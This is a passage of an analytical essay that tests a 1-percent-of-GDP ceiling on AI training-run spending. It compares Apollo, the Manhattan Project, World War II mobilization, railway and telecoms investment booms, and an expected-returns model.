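Spending in dollars peaked in fiscal 1967, but spending as a share of GDP peaked three years earlier, because the economy was growing faster than the program. The four years missing from the table together add only 0.14 percent of GDP, and the shares for all fourteen years sum to 3.2 percent. Dreier's figures are obligations, which NASA records when it signs a contract, so the payments came somewhat later.

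Scaling by GDP gives much larger modern equivalents than adjusting for inflation. Dreier's data summary, *Project Apollo 1960*, puts Apollo at $298 billion in 2024 prices, but at $655 billion when scaled to the same share of the economy in 2020. The inflation-adjusted figure is closer to what the same hardware and labor would cost now. The GDP-scaled figure, about 3.1 percent of GDP in 2020, is the relevant one for a ceiling stated as a share of output.

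### Why published peaks for Apollo differ

Stine's peak of 0.4 percent is based on $3.0 billion of direct costs in fiscal 1966. Including buildings and staff raises that year's share to 0.43 percent, and the share in fiscal 1964 was 0.48 percent.

Higher figures often count all of NASA. The agency's spending peaked at $5.9 billion, or 4.41 percent of the federal budget, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022). That is twice the 2.2 percent of outlays Stine gives for Apollo alone, and it comes to 0.76 percent of GDP. Dewey's estimate of about 0.7 percent a year is close to this figure. But NASA also launched weather satellites and planetary probes, and over the whole period only about three of every five dollars it spent went to the lunar effort, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

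The highest figure, 0.9 percent a year, comes from Cotra's statement that Apollo cost 3.6 percent of GDP over its four peak years. The program's entire cost, $25.8 billion, equaled 3.6 percent of fiscal 1965 GDP. But NASA spent that money over fourteen years, and only about half, $13.1 billion, in the four years of highest spending. Apollo averaged 0.44 percent of GDP in those four years.

| What the figure counts | Arithmetic | Share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
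|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, average year | $2.2 billion ÷ $1,049 billion (five years' GDP) | 0.21% | $67 billion |
| Manhattan, peak year | about $0.9 billion ÷ $224 billion | 0.4% | $127 billion |
| Manhattan, total cost, 1945 GDP | $2.2 billion ÷ $228 billion | 0.96% | $307 billion |
| Manhattan, total cost, 1941 GDP | $2.2 billion ÷ $129 billion | 1.7% | $540 billion |
| Apollo, average year | $25.8 billion ÷ $11,894 billion (fourteen years' GDP) | 0.22% | $69 billion |
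| Apollo, direct costs, fiscal 1966 | $3.0 billion ÷ $778 billion | 0.39% | $123 billion |
| Apollo, all costs, fiscal 1964 | $3.17 billion ÷ $661 billion | 0.48% | $153 billion |
| All of NASA, fiscal 1966 | $5.9 billion ÷ $778 billion | 0.76% | $241 billion |
| Apollo, total cost squeezed into four years | $25.8 billion ÷ $713 billion ÷ 4 | 0.90% | $288 billion |
| Apollo, total cost | sum of fourteen yearly shares | 3.2% | $1.03 trillion |

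Advocates of a national AI program make a milder version of the same mistake. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that both programs consumed about 0.4 percent of GDP annually, but that was the peak share, and each program consumed about half as much in an average year.

### What two successes can prove

A government that spent 0.4 percent of GDP on a project might have been able to afford more. According to Brookings, the Manhattan Project had cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars by August 1945, while the tanks the Army bought during the war cost $64 billion. The war budget could have covered three times as much spending on the bomb if officials had thought it necessary. The project's budget partly reflected what the bomb cost to build, so it is a poor measure of the most the country could have paid.

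Nobody chose these percentages in advance, either. The first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the final cost. Stine describes how congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the project. Apollo's budget was public and its overrun smaller. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, citing a biography of NASA administrator James Webb, reports that the agency first projected $10 billion and then $13 billion. Webb told Congress to expect more than $20 billion and explained to his staff that he had applied an "administrator's discount". Apollo is therefore better evidence of what a legislature will knowingly approve, while the Manhattan Project shows how far spending can grow once a government has committed itself in secret.

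Forecasters also pick these two projects because they were enormous and because they worked, so the projects' budgets overstate what a state would typically spend on an important technology. They may still understate the most a state could spend, since the largest of a few examples may be far below the limit.

American energy research in the 1970s was also a large technology program, but it had no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing. In 1977, four years after the Arab oil embargo, President Carter called the effort to solve the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". From 1975 to 1980 the government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology, in 2008 dollars, which matches Apollo's yearly average on Stine's figures. Because the economy had grown, the programs took only 0.1 percent of GDP even in their peak year. Most of their budgets then fell steadily through the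 1980s.

Congress also created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, which Stine attributes to cheaper energy, environmental problems, administrative trouble and the Reagan administration's lack of support. A forecaster who included these programs alongside the two successes would expect spending on a national technology drive to peak at between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of GDP. Four hand-picked cases provide little basis for a narrower estimate.

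Stine argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo, unlike energy research, had a perceived enemy and a single clear goal. American scientists feared a German bomb, and in April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. Artemis, the current US lunar program, has a similar goal but much less money. According to Dreier (2026) in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, NASA has spent about $6 billion a year on Artemis since 2017, adjusted for inflation, compared with about $42 billion in Apollo's peak year. As a share of GDP, Artemis gets about a twentieth of what Apollo got at its height. Private rockets and existing launch sites explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

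Both surges were short. Apollo stayed at or above 0.4 percent of GDP for four years. By the fiscal year that ended just before the first landing, its share had fallen by almost half. NASA reported in its fiscal 1974 budget proposal that the program had met its objectives and needed no further funding. The Manhattan Project also wound down after the war, although the new Atomic Energy Commission took over its plants and kept making weapons.

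Cotra's cap, by contrast, applies in every year from the mid-2040s to 2100. A short surge might still be enough, because a transformative system has to be trained only once. But a forecaster who relies on a surge needs a reason to expect it in a particular year, and the historical surges depended on a rival. An AI race might last longer than the race to the Moon because it has no obvious finish line, but the lack of a clear goal could equally make it harder to fund in the first place, as it did for energy.

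### From a program to a training run

Even if a state were willing to spend 0.4 percent of GDP on AI, only part of that would pay for its largest training run. The Manhattan Project's most expensive site, the K-25 uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $512 million, or 27 percent of the project's total to the end of 1945. Apollo's Saturn V rocket took a similar share, $6.6 billion of the $25.8 billion total. If one training run took a quarter of a program's peak-year budget, it would cost 0.10 to 0.12 percent of GDP, or $32 billion to $38 billion in 2026. If it took between a tenth and a half of the budget, the two ends of Cotra's ratio, it would cost 0.04 to 0.24 percent of GDP.

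K-25 didn't take a larger share partly because the project paid for several routes to a bomb at once. It enriched uranium by three different methods, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and built heavy-water plants in case the graphite in Hanford's reactors proved unsuitable. An AI program in a hurry might also hedge by funding several competing training runs. The Apollo-style program that Chessen and Martell propose would leave still less for any one run, because it would also pay for power plants, education, data collection and safety research.

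K-25 also resembles a data center more than a training run. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) separates plant costs from operating costs, with plant making up 73 percent of the whole project's cost and 89 percent of K-25's. The government bought a factory that could keep enriching uranium for many more bombs. K-25 cost 0.22 percent of GDP in 1945, and the same share of GDP in 2026 would be $71 billion. If a government spent that much on computing hardware with a five-year life and used all of it for a six-month run, the run's amortized cost would be about $7 billion, or 0.02 percent of GDP.

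A government could raise the figure by concentrating its resources on one run. Apollo's shares of GDP in its four biggest years add up to 1.76 percent, which would be $560 billion in 2026. If a government spent that much on data centers, about $380 billion would go to computing hardware at Epoch AI's typical proportions. If the hardware lasts five years and the government used all of it for a single nine-month run, the run's amortized cost would be $57 billion, or 0.18 percent of GDP. At rental prices, which Cotra uses for her cap, the run might cost 0.36 percent.

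None of these calculations reaches 1 percent. The best argument for that figure is still Apollo's total cost, since a run at Cotra's cap would cost less than a third as much relative to GDP. But a run lasts months, and a government renting the computation would have to pay for it within a year or two. In the two consecutive years when Apollo took the largest share of GDP, the whole program's spending added up to 0.93 percent of GDP.

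The budgets therefore provide a precedent for a state program to spend a total of about 0.4 to 0.5 percent of national GDP in its peak year. For the computation in one training run, they support a figure closer to 0.1 or 0.2 percent, or up to about 0.4 percent if the state gives up nearly everything else. A modeller who believes a state would spend more can cite the same government's spending on tanks, but that precedent comes from a war economy.

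The two programs are weak evidence in either direction about how much private developers might spend, because the government was the only customer for both. An AI company expects customers to pay for its model, so it could rationally spend more than 0.4 percent of GDP if it expected large enough sales. It would also face market risks that NASA never did. Energy research is a closer parallel in that respect, because its results had to compete with oil on price, and support for it fell along with the oil price.

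## Using wartime mobilization as a yardstick

The United States spent 43 percent of its GDP on defense in 1944, about a hundred times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. An economy can therefore move far more than 1 percent of its output to a new purpose within a few years. But a single project may not be able to absorb that much. The 1944 spending covered eleven million people in uniform and nearly everything they used, while the two large weapon programs examined below each took roughly 1 percent of GDP a year or less.

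### How much output went to the war

The American shares in the table are defense spending divided by GDP, calculated from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis series *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* and *Gross Domestic Product*. The figures for the other countries are military spending as a share of national income, from *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998).

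| Year | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.8% | 15% | 23% | – |
| 1940 | 2.7% | 44% | 40% | 17% |
| 1941 | 11.9% | 53% | 52% | 28% |
| 1942 | 32.2% | 52% | 64% | 61% |
| 1943 | 42.7% | 55% | 70% | 61% |
| 1944 | 43.3% | 53% | – | 53% |
| 1945 | 37.2% | – | – | – |
| 1946 | 12.3% | – | – | – |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the countries' accounts define national income differently and the Soviet figures use 1937 prices. Harrison, an economic historian, thinks Germany's share probably reached three-quarters in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed. Applied to 2026 GDP, the American peak would be $13.8 trillion a year, nearly fourteen times what the AI sector invests worldwide.

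Other published figures for the American peak run from 37.5 to 54 percent. *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett, 2010) gives the lower figure, using federal budget outlays and taking 1945 as the peak year. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) gives the higher figure, for 1944, as a share of net national product. That measure leaves out indirect taxes and the wear on buildings and machines, which together made up more than a fifth of American output, so the same spending makes up a larger share of it.

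Mixing the two denominators misled the historian Berenice Carroll, who concluded that Britain had committed 64 percent of its income to the war and the United States at most 42 percent. She had used net output for Britain and gross output for America. Harrison redid the comparison using net output for both. He also separated what each country used from what it paid for itself, since the United States was supplying its allies through the Lend-Lease program. Britain used more, at 57 percent of net output against 47, while the United States paid for more out of its own production, at 54 percent against 47. The figures in the table suit a forecaster who wants a share of GDP, but they aren't comparable with shares of net output.

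### Where the output came from

Economic growth supplied much of the American war effort. Real GDP rose by 77 percent between 1940 and 1944, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series, as the unemployed found work and idle factories reopened. Adjusted for inflation using economy-wide prices, non-defense output was about 3 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940. Harrison finds that growth covered two-thirds of the increase in war spending and that household consumption kept rising. Tassava, who wrote a history of the American war economy, adds that the quality of life often improved too.

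These comparisons probably make the war years look better than they were, because official prices mean less when goods are scarce or unavailable. Americans couldn't buy a new car for most of the war, whatever they earned. They also gave up the extra consumption that the growth would otherwise have allowed.

Other countries had less slack. In Britain, growth supplied just over half of the increase in domestically financed war spending, and the rest came out of other uses of income. The Soviet economy was already fully employed before the war, so rearmament largely displaced household consumption. Invasion then cut output by more than two-fifths between 1940 and 1942, while the military share kept rising. Harrison doubts that the country could have sustained the 1942 level for more than a year.

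An AI program launched in an economy without mass unemployment would be closer to the British case than the American one. This hardly matters for a program of 1 percent of GDP, which a few months of ordinary growth would cover, but a program of 10 percent would require households or other investors to cut their spending substantially.

The American government raised the money mainly by borrowing. *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt* shows that the government spent $127 billion in fiscal years 1941 to 1943, while its debt to the public grew by $85 billion, or two-thirds of that spending. Households, banks and companies bought the bonds. Taxes rose later, taking federal revenue from about 7 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 21 percent in fiscal 1944.

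If governments had relied on spending alone, they would have bid up the price of steel and labor. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt explain in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* that governments intervene more in wartime markets because sudden changes in demand cause bottlenecks. The United States controlled prices and wages, rationed consumer goods and decided which factories could have scarce materials. Car manufacturers stopped making civilian models in early 1942 and turned their plants over to military work. Britain went further and directed workers to particular jobs, which the United States never did.

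The first year of mobilization was chaotic. By the middle of 1942, American agencies had issued war contracts worth more than the country's entire output in 1941, and they were competing for the same factories. They took eighteen months to settle into a workable system of controls.

Spending still rose very quickly. Large-scale American rearmament began in mid-1940, after the fall of France, and defense was close to its peak share of GDP by 1943. Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime planning official, estimated that American output of combat munitions rose from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $38 billion in 1943, in 1944 prices. Output therefore grew 2.9-fold a year, which is within the range of recent estimates of how fast the cost of AI training runs is growing. In 1944 munitions output grew by only about a tenth. A model in which spending rises rapidly and then flattens abruptly fits this history better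 than one in which it slows gradually over decades.

### What single programs cost

About 44 percent of American defense spending in 1943 was investment in long-lived goods such as ships, aircraft and bases, according to DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)*, a copy of the official accounts. This investment rose from 0.8 percent of GDP in 1940 to 18.8 percent in 1943. The rest, $48.7 billion according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures* series, covered pay, food, fuel and other running costs. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables* gives a higher figure for defense capital spending, 30.3 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943, probably because it counts more of the military's weapons and supplies as capital.

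A single weapon program is a closer match for a training run. The B-29, the long-range bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, cost more than the Manhattan Project. The usual estimate for designing and producing it is about $3 billion, or 1.3 percent of 1945 GDP. That spending was spread over several years. If half of it fell in 1944, the program cost 0.7 percent of GDP that year.

By Brookings' figures, the Army's tanks cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project. That was roughly $6 billion in the dollars of the time, twice the cost of the B-29. American factories built 39 percent of their wartime tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943, according to Harrison's production figures. If spending was proportional to the number built, tank spending was about 1.1 percent of GDP that year.

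| What the figure counts | Amount | Share of that year's GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defense spending, 1944 | $97.3 billion | 43.3% | $13.8 trillion |
| Defense investment, 1943 | $38.1 billion | 18.8% | $6.0 trillion |
| Army tanks, 1943 | about $2.3 billion | 1.1% | $360 billion |
| B-29, if half its cost fell in 1944 | about $1.5 billion | 0.7% | $210 billion |

A country spending more than 40 percent of its GDP on a war devoted about the same share of output to two of its major weapon programs as Cotra's cap allows for one training run. Both programs also bought thousands of separate machines from many factories. The Army could have stopped at half the number and still had something useful, unlike a developer that stopped halfway through a training run.

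No program took much more, partly because weapons depend on each other. Tanks need crews, fuel and ships to carry them. Commanders also had no single weapon they could rely on to win. Harrison points out that the atomic bomb might have failed, so the Allies had to keep producing ordinary weapons in enormous quantities until it was ready. A government that believed one AI system would decide a conflict might concentrate its spending far more than any war economy did, but it would need great confidence in a system that nobody had yet trained.

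### Whether AI spending could grow the same way

Investment on a wartime scale would be enough to pay for a training run above Cotra's cap. Suppose a government spent 18.8 percent of 2026 GDP on data centers in one year, the share of GDP that the United States put into military investment in 1943. At Epoch AI's typical proportions, about $4.1 trillion would go to computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years and the government used all of it for a single nine-month run, the run's amortized cost would be about $610 billion, or 1.9 percent of GDP.

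It would be hard to find $4.1 trillion of hardware to buy, since that is six times what the whole AI sector is spending on hardware in 2026. The wartime economy grew quickly partly because the military wanted many different things. Between 1942 and 1944 American factories produced 10.7 million rifles and carbines, 86,000 tanks, 153,000 combat aircraft and 6,755 major naval vessels. Shipyards, engine plants and rifle makers could all expand at once, and many could convert equipment they already had. AI spending goes mostly to advanced chips, and as Davidson recognized, governments can't convert other factories to make those.

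Even during the war, complicated weapons took longer than the general mobilization. The Army asked manufacturers for B-29 designs in early 1940, and the bomber didn't fly a combat mission until June 1944. Britain and the United States also built some munitions plants that then stood idle for lack of workers or materials. A government that bought chips faster than it could supply them with power would likewise leave some of them idle.

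Prices would also behave differently. In Harrison's table, American military spending in 1944 was 42 percent of output at that year's prices and 45 percent at 1958 prices, so the spending was buying real weapons, not just raising prices. A sudden order for most of the world's advanced chips would mainly raise their price, and price controls wouldn't produce more of them.

Supply shortages limited wartime mobilization in Italy and Japan. Both were fighting for national survival by the end of the war, yet Italy's military share never passed 23 percent of GDP, and Japan's was only 33 percent in 1942. Harrison attributes these low shares mainly to the loss of imported fuel and materials, which economic controls could not replace. Japan did reach 76 percent in 1944, and its economy collapsed soon afterwards. Most countries import their advanced chips, so if a conflict cut off the supply, a government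 willing to spend 10 percent of GDP on AI might find very little to buy.

### What governments spent before they felt threatened

Wartime levels of spending also require consent, which is lacking in peacetime. Britain began to rearm in 1935, when its planners named Germany and Japan as potential aggressors, but three years later it was spending only 7 percent of national income on defense. Until March 1938 official policy was that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade, and ministers worried more about financial instability than about attack. The United States spent an even smaller share, below 3 percent in 1940, when the war in Europe had already begun.

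Dictatorships raised military spending earlier than democracies did. Germany was spending a sixth of its national income on the military in 1938, and the Soviet Union perhaps a fifth in 1940, before either was fully at war. A ceiling based on what a democracy would accept may therefore be too low for an authoritarian rival.

Most American wars have cost far less than the Second World War. Daggett estimates that fighting in Korea cost 4.2 percent of GDP in its peak year, Vietnam 2.3 percent, and Iraq and Afghanistan together 1.2 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* notes that no other government program has matched the scale of 1940s spending.

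The Cold War is a better precedent for a long rivalry without full mobilization. Total U.S. defense spending was 13.2 percent of GDP in 1952 and 9.5 percent in 1968. Subtracting Daggett's estimates of what the Korean and Vietnam wars cost in those years leaves 9.0 and 7.2 percent, which paid for standing forces elsewhere. American voters accepted this spending for years because they feared the Soviet Union. They might accept a national AI program costing several percent of GDP for a similar reason. However, Cold War budgets supported millions of people and fleets of equipment, and a training run would be only part of an AI program.

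One percent of GDP is therefore a poor choice for a hard economic limit. A forecaster can defend a higher ceiling in a scenario where a government believes national survival depends on AI and has enough chips to act on it. The war economies provide no estimate of how likely such a scenario is. The higher ceiling should also be temporary, since American defense spending fell from 43 percent of GDP to 12 percent within two years of its peak.

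## Using private investment booms as yardsticks

Private investors have also put far more than 1 percent of GDP into a new technology, in peacetime and without a government directing them. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that at the height of Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, investors spent more than twice as much on railways as the country spent on its military. In 1847, the peak year, they invested about £44 million, when the whole government budget was about £50 million. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7 percent of GDP and half of all investment in the British economy. That is consistent with Odlyzko's calculation that the same share of the US economy at the time he wrote would have been over $1 trillion.

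Railway investment was spread across many companies, and the lines they built could earn fares for decades. A training run has one developer and uses chips that lose most of their value within a few years, so the railway comparison supports a ceiling for a single run much lower than 7 percent of economic output.

### Averages and peak years

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the AI buildout with five earlier American booms by their average yearly investment. The table adds peak-year figures where they exist, and two booms he does not include.

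| Boom | Who paid | Yearly average, share of GDP | Peak year, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Private investors | 3–4%, if spread over five years | about 7% (1847) |
| US canals | State governments and private investors | 0.66% | – |
| US railways, 1870–1890 | Private investors, with government help | 2.24% | 6.0% (1870) |
| US electrification, early 20th century | Mostly private companies | 0.5% | – |
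| US highways, 1956–1973 | Government | 1.13% | 2.0% (1964) |
| US telecoms, 1996–2003 | Private companies | 1.1% | 1.2% (2000) |
| US housing, to 2005 | Mostly private buyers and builders | – | 6.6% (2005) |

The peaks for American railways and highways come from an investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, and are the least reliable figures in the table. The telecoms and housing peaks come from *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* by Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo.

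Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average for AI, 3.63 percent of US GDP, is higher than the average of any boom he compares it with. A columnist in The Irish Times concluded that AI would be the biggest investment boom in any single sector, but that is true only if housing is excluded. Slok's figures imply that housing investment was already about 4.4 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s, before the housing boom began.

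Ranking the booms by their peak years gives a different order. Slok reports a consensus forecast that the big cloud companies will invest about 3 percent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. That is more than twice the telecoms peak, but about half the peak for housing or for railways in either country.

Adding up the yearly shares changes the ranking again. Spending on American railways came to about 47 percent of one year's GDP over the 21 years from 1870 to 1890. The AI projection comes to 29 percent over eight years, highways to 20 percent and telecoms to 9 percent. AI spending would therefore be more concentrated than railway spending but smaller in total.

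Small differences between the averages mean little. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put electrification at 1.1 percent, highways at 1.6 percent and telecoms at 0.8 percent. By September he had halved the figure for electrification and raised the one for telecoms, which reversed their order. Railways stayed well ahead, at 2.4 percent in March and 2.24 percent in September, although he changed the starting year from 1865 to 1870.

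A ceiling that applies every year for decades needs support from long-run averages, while peak years are more relevant to a ceiling on how much investors might spend in a single burst.

### The British railway mania

Railway promoters needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Speculation was wildest in the autumn of 1845, but spending peaked two years later, because companies usually took about a year to start building and several more to finish.

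Individuals, many of whom had never owned shares before, supplied nearly all the money for the British railway mania. In other countries, including the United States, governments helped pay for the railways, so the British mania is the clearest precedent for what private investors will do by themselves.

These railway investors hoped for dividends of 10 percent a year. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, reports that ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83 percent in 1850 and only 3.06 percent in 1858, when government bonds paid between 3 and 3.5 percent. Charlotte Brontë owned shares originally priced at £50 that rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. People who had lent to the railways or bought preference shares, which receive their dividends first, earned an average of 5 percent in 1850, with almost no defaults.

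The new lines attracted too little traffic to pay what investors expected. Odlyzko argues that trustworthy figures available at the time would have shown this, and that investors ignored them. He traces their confidence to a railway mania in the 1830s that was about half the size. Share prices had collapsed then too, but the lines were successful a few years later and investors earned more than the market return, which gave anyone who remembered the episode a reason to dismiss later warnings.

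Railway investment continued long after the enthusiasm had gone. In 1850 Parliament approved only 8 miles of new railway, yet companies still spent more on construction than in any year before 1845. They had already put so much money into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. Forecasters should therefore not expect AI spending to fall in the same year as AI share prices, at least on data centers already under construction.

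Britain's earlier railway mania left a national network that was of great use to the country but, for a long time, not to its ordinary shareholders. Another mania in the 1860s added about 5,000 miles to a network of 10,000. Investors now distrusted ordinary shares, so promoters and building contractors found ways to borrow more than the rules allowed and to hide it. Rising interest rates didn't stop them. The boom ended when the finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866 and railway shares crashed the following year. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes how AI companies have also begun to rely more on debt.

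Odlyzko estimates that the manias of the 1840s and 1860s each absorbed, in total, 15 to 20 percent of one year's GDP. In 2010 he compared the 1840s mania to spending $4 trillion in the American economy of that time, which implies more than a quarter of GDP. Even the lower estimate is several times Apollo's cost as a share of GDP.

Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years, with much less building in between. Cotra's spending curve, in contrast, rises smoothly. If AI investment follows the railway pattern, the budget for the largest training run could climb above such a curve for a few years and then drop well below it.

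### The American telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, American telephone and network companies built fiber-optic lines across the country to carry internet traffic. They borrowed much of the money, and the sector owed about $1 trillion by the time it crashed. Lenders and shareholders expected traffic to grow very fast. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year.

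Even doubling every year is very fast growth, but several companies had built competing networks for the same customers. Prices fell, revenue was too low to service the debt, and more than twenty telecoms companies went bankrupt. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, collapsed in 2002.

The telecoms boom was small compared with the railway boom. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, and Slok finds that it had risen by only 0.4 percentage points in the late 1990s, so the sector would have invested most of the 1.1 percent average in the table anyway. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fiber cost around $100 billion, or about 1 percent of US GDP in 2000. This is the same share as Cotra's cap, but the spending was spread over several years and paid for several national networks.

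Housing investment rose from 5.1 percent of GDP in 2002 to 6.6 percent in 2005, then fell to 3.0 percent by the end of 2008. Telecoms investors lost confidence at 1.2 percent and housing investors at more than five times that, so private booms don't end at a fixed share of GDP. In both booms, buyers had borrowed against income or prices that didn't materialize.

The fiber stayed in the ground after the crash, and new owners who had bought it cheaply used it as internet traffic kept growing. EconoFact describes a similar pattern for railways and the internet, with disappointing profits in the short to medium term and sizeable returns later. Investment in a technology can also continue after a crash. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* links the American financial panics of 1873, 1893 and 1896 to overinvestment in railways, and the 1873 panic fell within the two decades when railway investment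 averaged 2.24 percent of GDP.

### How long the assets last

The owner of an AI data center has much less time to wait for demand to catch up than a railway company had, because the equipment doesn't last as long. The table compares equipment that lasts five years, as earlier sections assumed for AI hardware, with equipment that lasts forty, a rough figure for railway structures. It does not account for economic growth or changes in prices.

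| | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of all equipment in use, if investors spend 1% of GDP every year | 5% of GDP | 40% of GDP |
| Yearly spending needed to maintain equipment that cost 20% of GDP | 4% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP |
| Yearly income, after running costs, that earns 10% on a $100 investment | $26 | $10 |

Suppose investors put 20 percent of GDP into railways during one boom and the same share into chips during another, then cut spending on each to 0.5 percent of GDP a year. That would be enough to maintain the whole railway, but after five years it would support only an eighth of the original chip hardware.

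The computing equipment, about two-thirds of an AI data center's cost, wears out this quickly, but the buildings and power connections should last much longer. At Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average, the United States would spend about 2.4 percent of GDP a year on computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, investors would have to keep spending that much after 2032 just to maintain the value of what they had installed. This replacement spending would be a larger share of GDP than American railway investment averaged while companies were still building the network.

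Cheaper chips make replacement less of a burden. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power costs less than a quarter as much after five years. Replacing the computing power, rather than the dollar value, would then take only about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, but computing capacity would stop growing.

A short asset life can also keep investment high, because chips need replacing for as long as people use AI, whereas railway construction slows once the main towns have lines. If AI earns enough, the sector could keep spending several percent of GDP indefinitely, which no railway boom did. If the income arrives late, the boom should end sooner than a railway boom of the same size would. Victorian shareholders who were disappointed in 1850 still owned lines that could carry passengers in 1870, but chips bought in 2027 will be obsolete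 by the early 2030s, even if they have had too few customers by then.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans secured on AI chips with the financing of aircraft, which airlines lease for many years. Chips are worse collateral because they have a shorter working life and their resale value depends on what kinds of models developers want to run. A bank that repossesses a three-year-old chip from a bankrupt borrower can't expect to sell it for much.

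AI investment could plausibly reach 6 or 7 percent of GDP for a year or two if investors become as confident as railway investors were in 1845. Such a brief peak is poor evidence for a permanent ceiling at that level, because sustaining the spending would require AI to earn back the cost of most of its equipment every five years.

### From a boom to a training run

A boom on the scale of the railway mania would raise AI investment to 3 or 4 percent of GDP a year, roughly the level Van Nieuwerburgh projects. At that level, a single training run could reach Cotra's spending cap only if one developer took over most of the country's new computing capacity for it.

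None of these booms put so much of its money into one project. Railway investors could choose among many companies, and a finished line between two towns could earn money even if the rest of the network failed. Homebuilders spread their money over millions of houses. A developer that spent a large part of a national boom's money on one training run would be asking investors to depend on a single outcome. Investors might still agree if smaller runs had paid off reliably, as the success of the 1830s railways encouraged the much larger investment of the 1840s.

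A crash could also make a large run cheaper. After the telecoms bust, new owners bought fiber for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. If many AI companies failed, a surviving developer or a government could buy or rent their chips at similar discounts, provided it did so before the chips became obsolete. The largest run could then use more computation than any before it while costing a smaller share of GDP.

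## Deriving a ceiling from expected returns

A forecaster can calculate what a developer ought to spend from what it expects to earn, rather than from what governments and investors spent on past projects and booms. A system that could do much of the world's work might be worth far more than a railway. Under this approach, the developer should keep spending until it expects the last dollar to return no more than a dollar. Cotra suggested this kind of estimate as an alternative to her own cap.

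### The condition for one firm

For a firm considering a single project:

expected value = p × s × V

Here p is the probability that the project succeeds, s is the share of the resulting value that the firm keeps as profit, and V is the value the system creates over its useful life, discounted because later income is worth less.

A firm that spent the whole expected value would only break even on average. It should usually stop earlier, because each extra dollar of computation adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If e is the percentage by which 1 percent more spending raises p, the last dollar returns exactly a dollar when:

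best spending = e × p × s × V

The elasticity e is the percentage by which the chance of success rises when spending rises by 1 percent. If ten times the spending would double the chance of success, e is about 0.3, and the firm should spend about 30 percent of the expected value. If e were above 1, the firm should keep increasing its spending until e fell below 1.

For a developer, a 10 percent chance of capturing 1 percent of world output for ten years is worth, without discounting, 1 percent of one year's GWP. That is $1.26 trillion in 2026, or about 4 percent of US GDP. With e at 0.3, the developer should spend $380 billion, or 1.2 percent of US GDP.

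That sum covers the whole project, however many years it takes. If the final training run accounts for between a tenth and half of the cost, as Cotra assumed, it comes to between 0.12 and 0.6 percent of US GDP. The developer should count its chips at their amortized or rental cost.

One percent of world output would be a very large yearly profit for one developer. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, so the developer's profit would equal about 2.5 percent of all workers' pay. The paper also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years. If the effect were that small worldwide, the developer would have to keep more than half of everything AI added, unless it also took income from workers or other firms.

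The table keeps e at 0.3 and varies the other inputs. It assumes that the income lasts ten years, starting a year after the spending, and that world output stays at its 2026 level.

| Chance of success | Share of world output captured | Discount rate | Expected value, share of GWP | Best spending, share of GWP | Best spending, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0.004% |
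| 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1% | 25% | 0.36% | 0.11% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.61% | 0.18% | 0.73% |
| 10% | 1% | None | 1.0% | 0.30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 3.1% | 0.92% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 39% | 12% | 46% |

The highest estimated ceiling is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Most of the spread comes from the chance of success and the captured share, the two inputs with the least evidence. Raising the discount rate from 10 to 25 percent lowers the ceiling by only about two-fifths.

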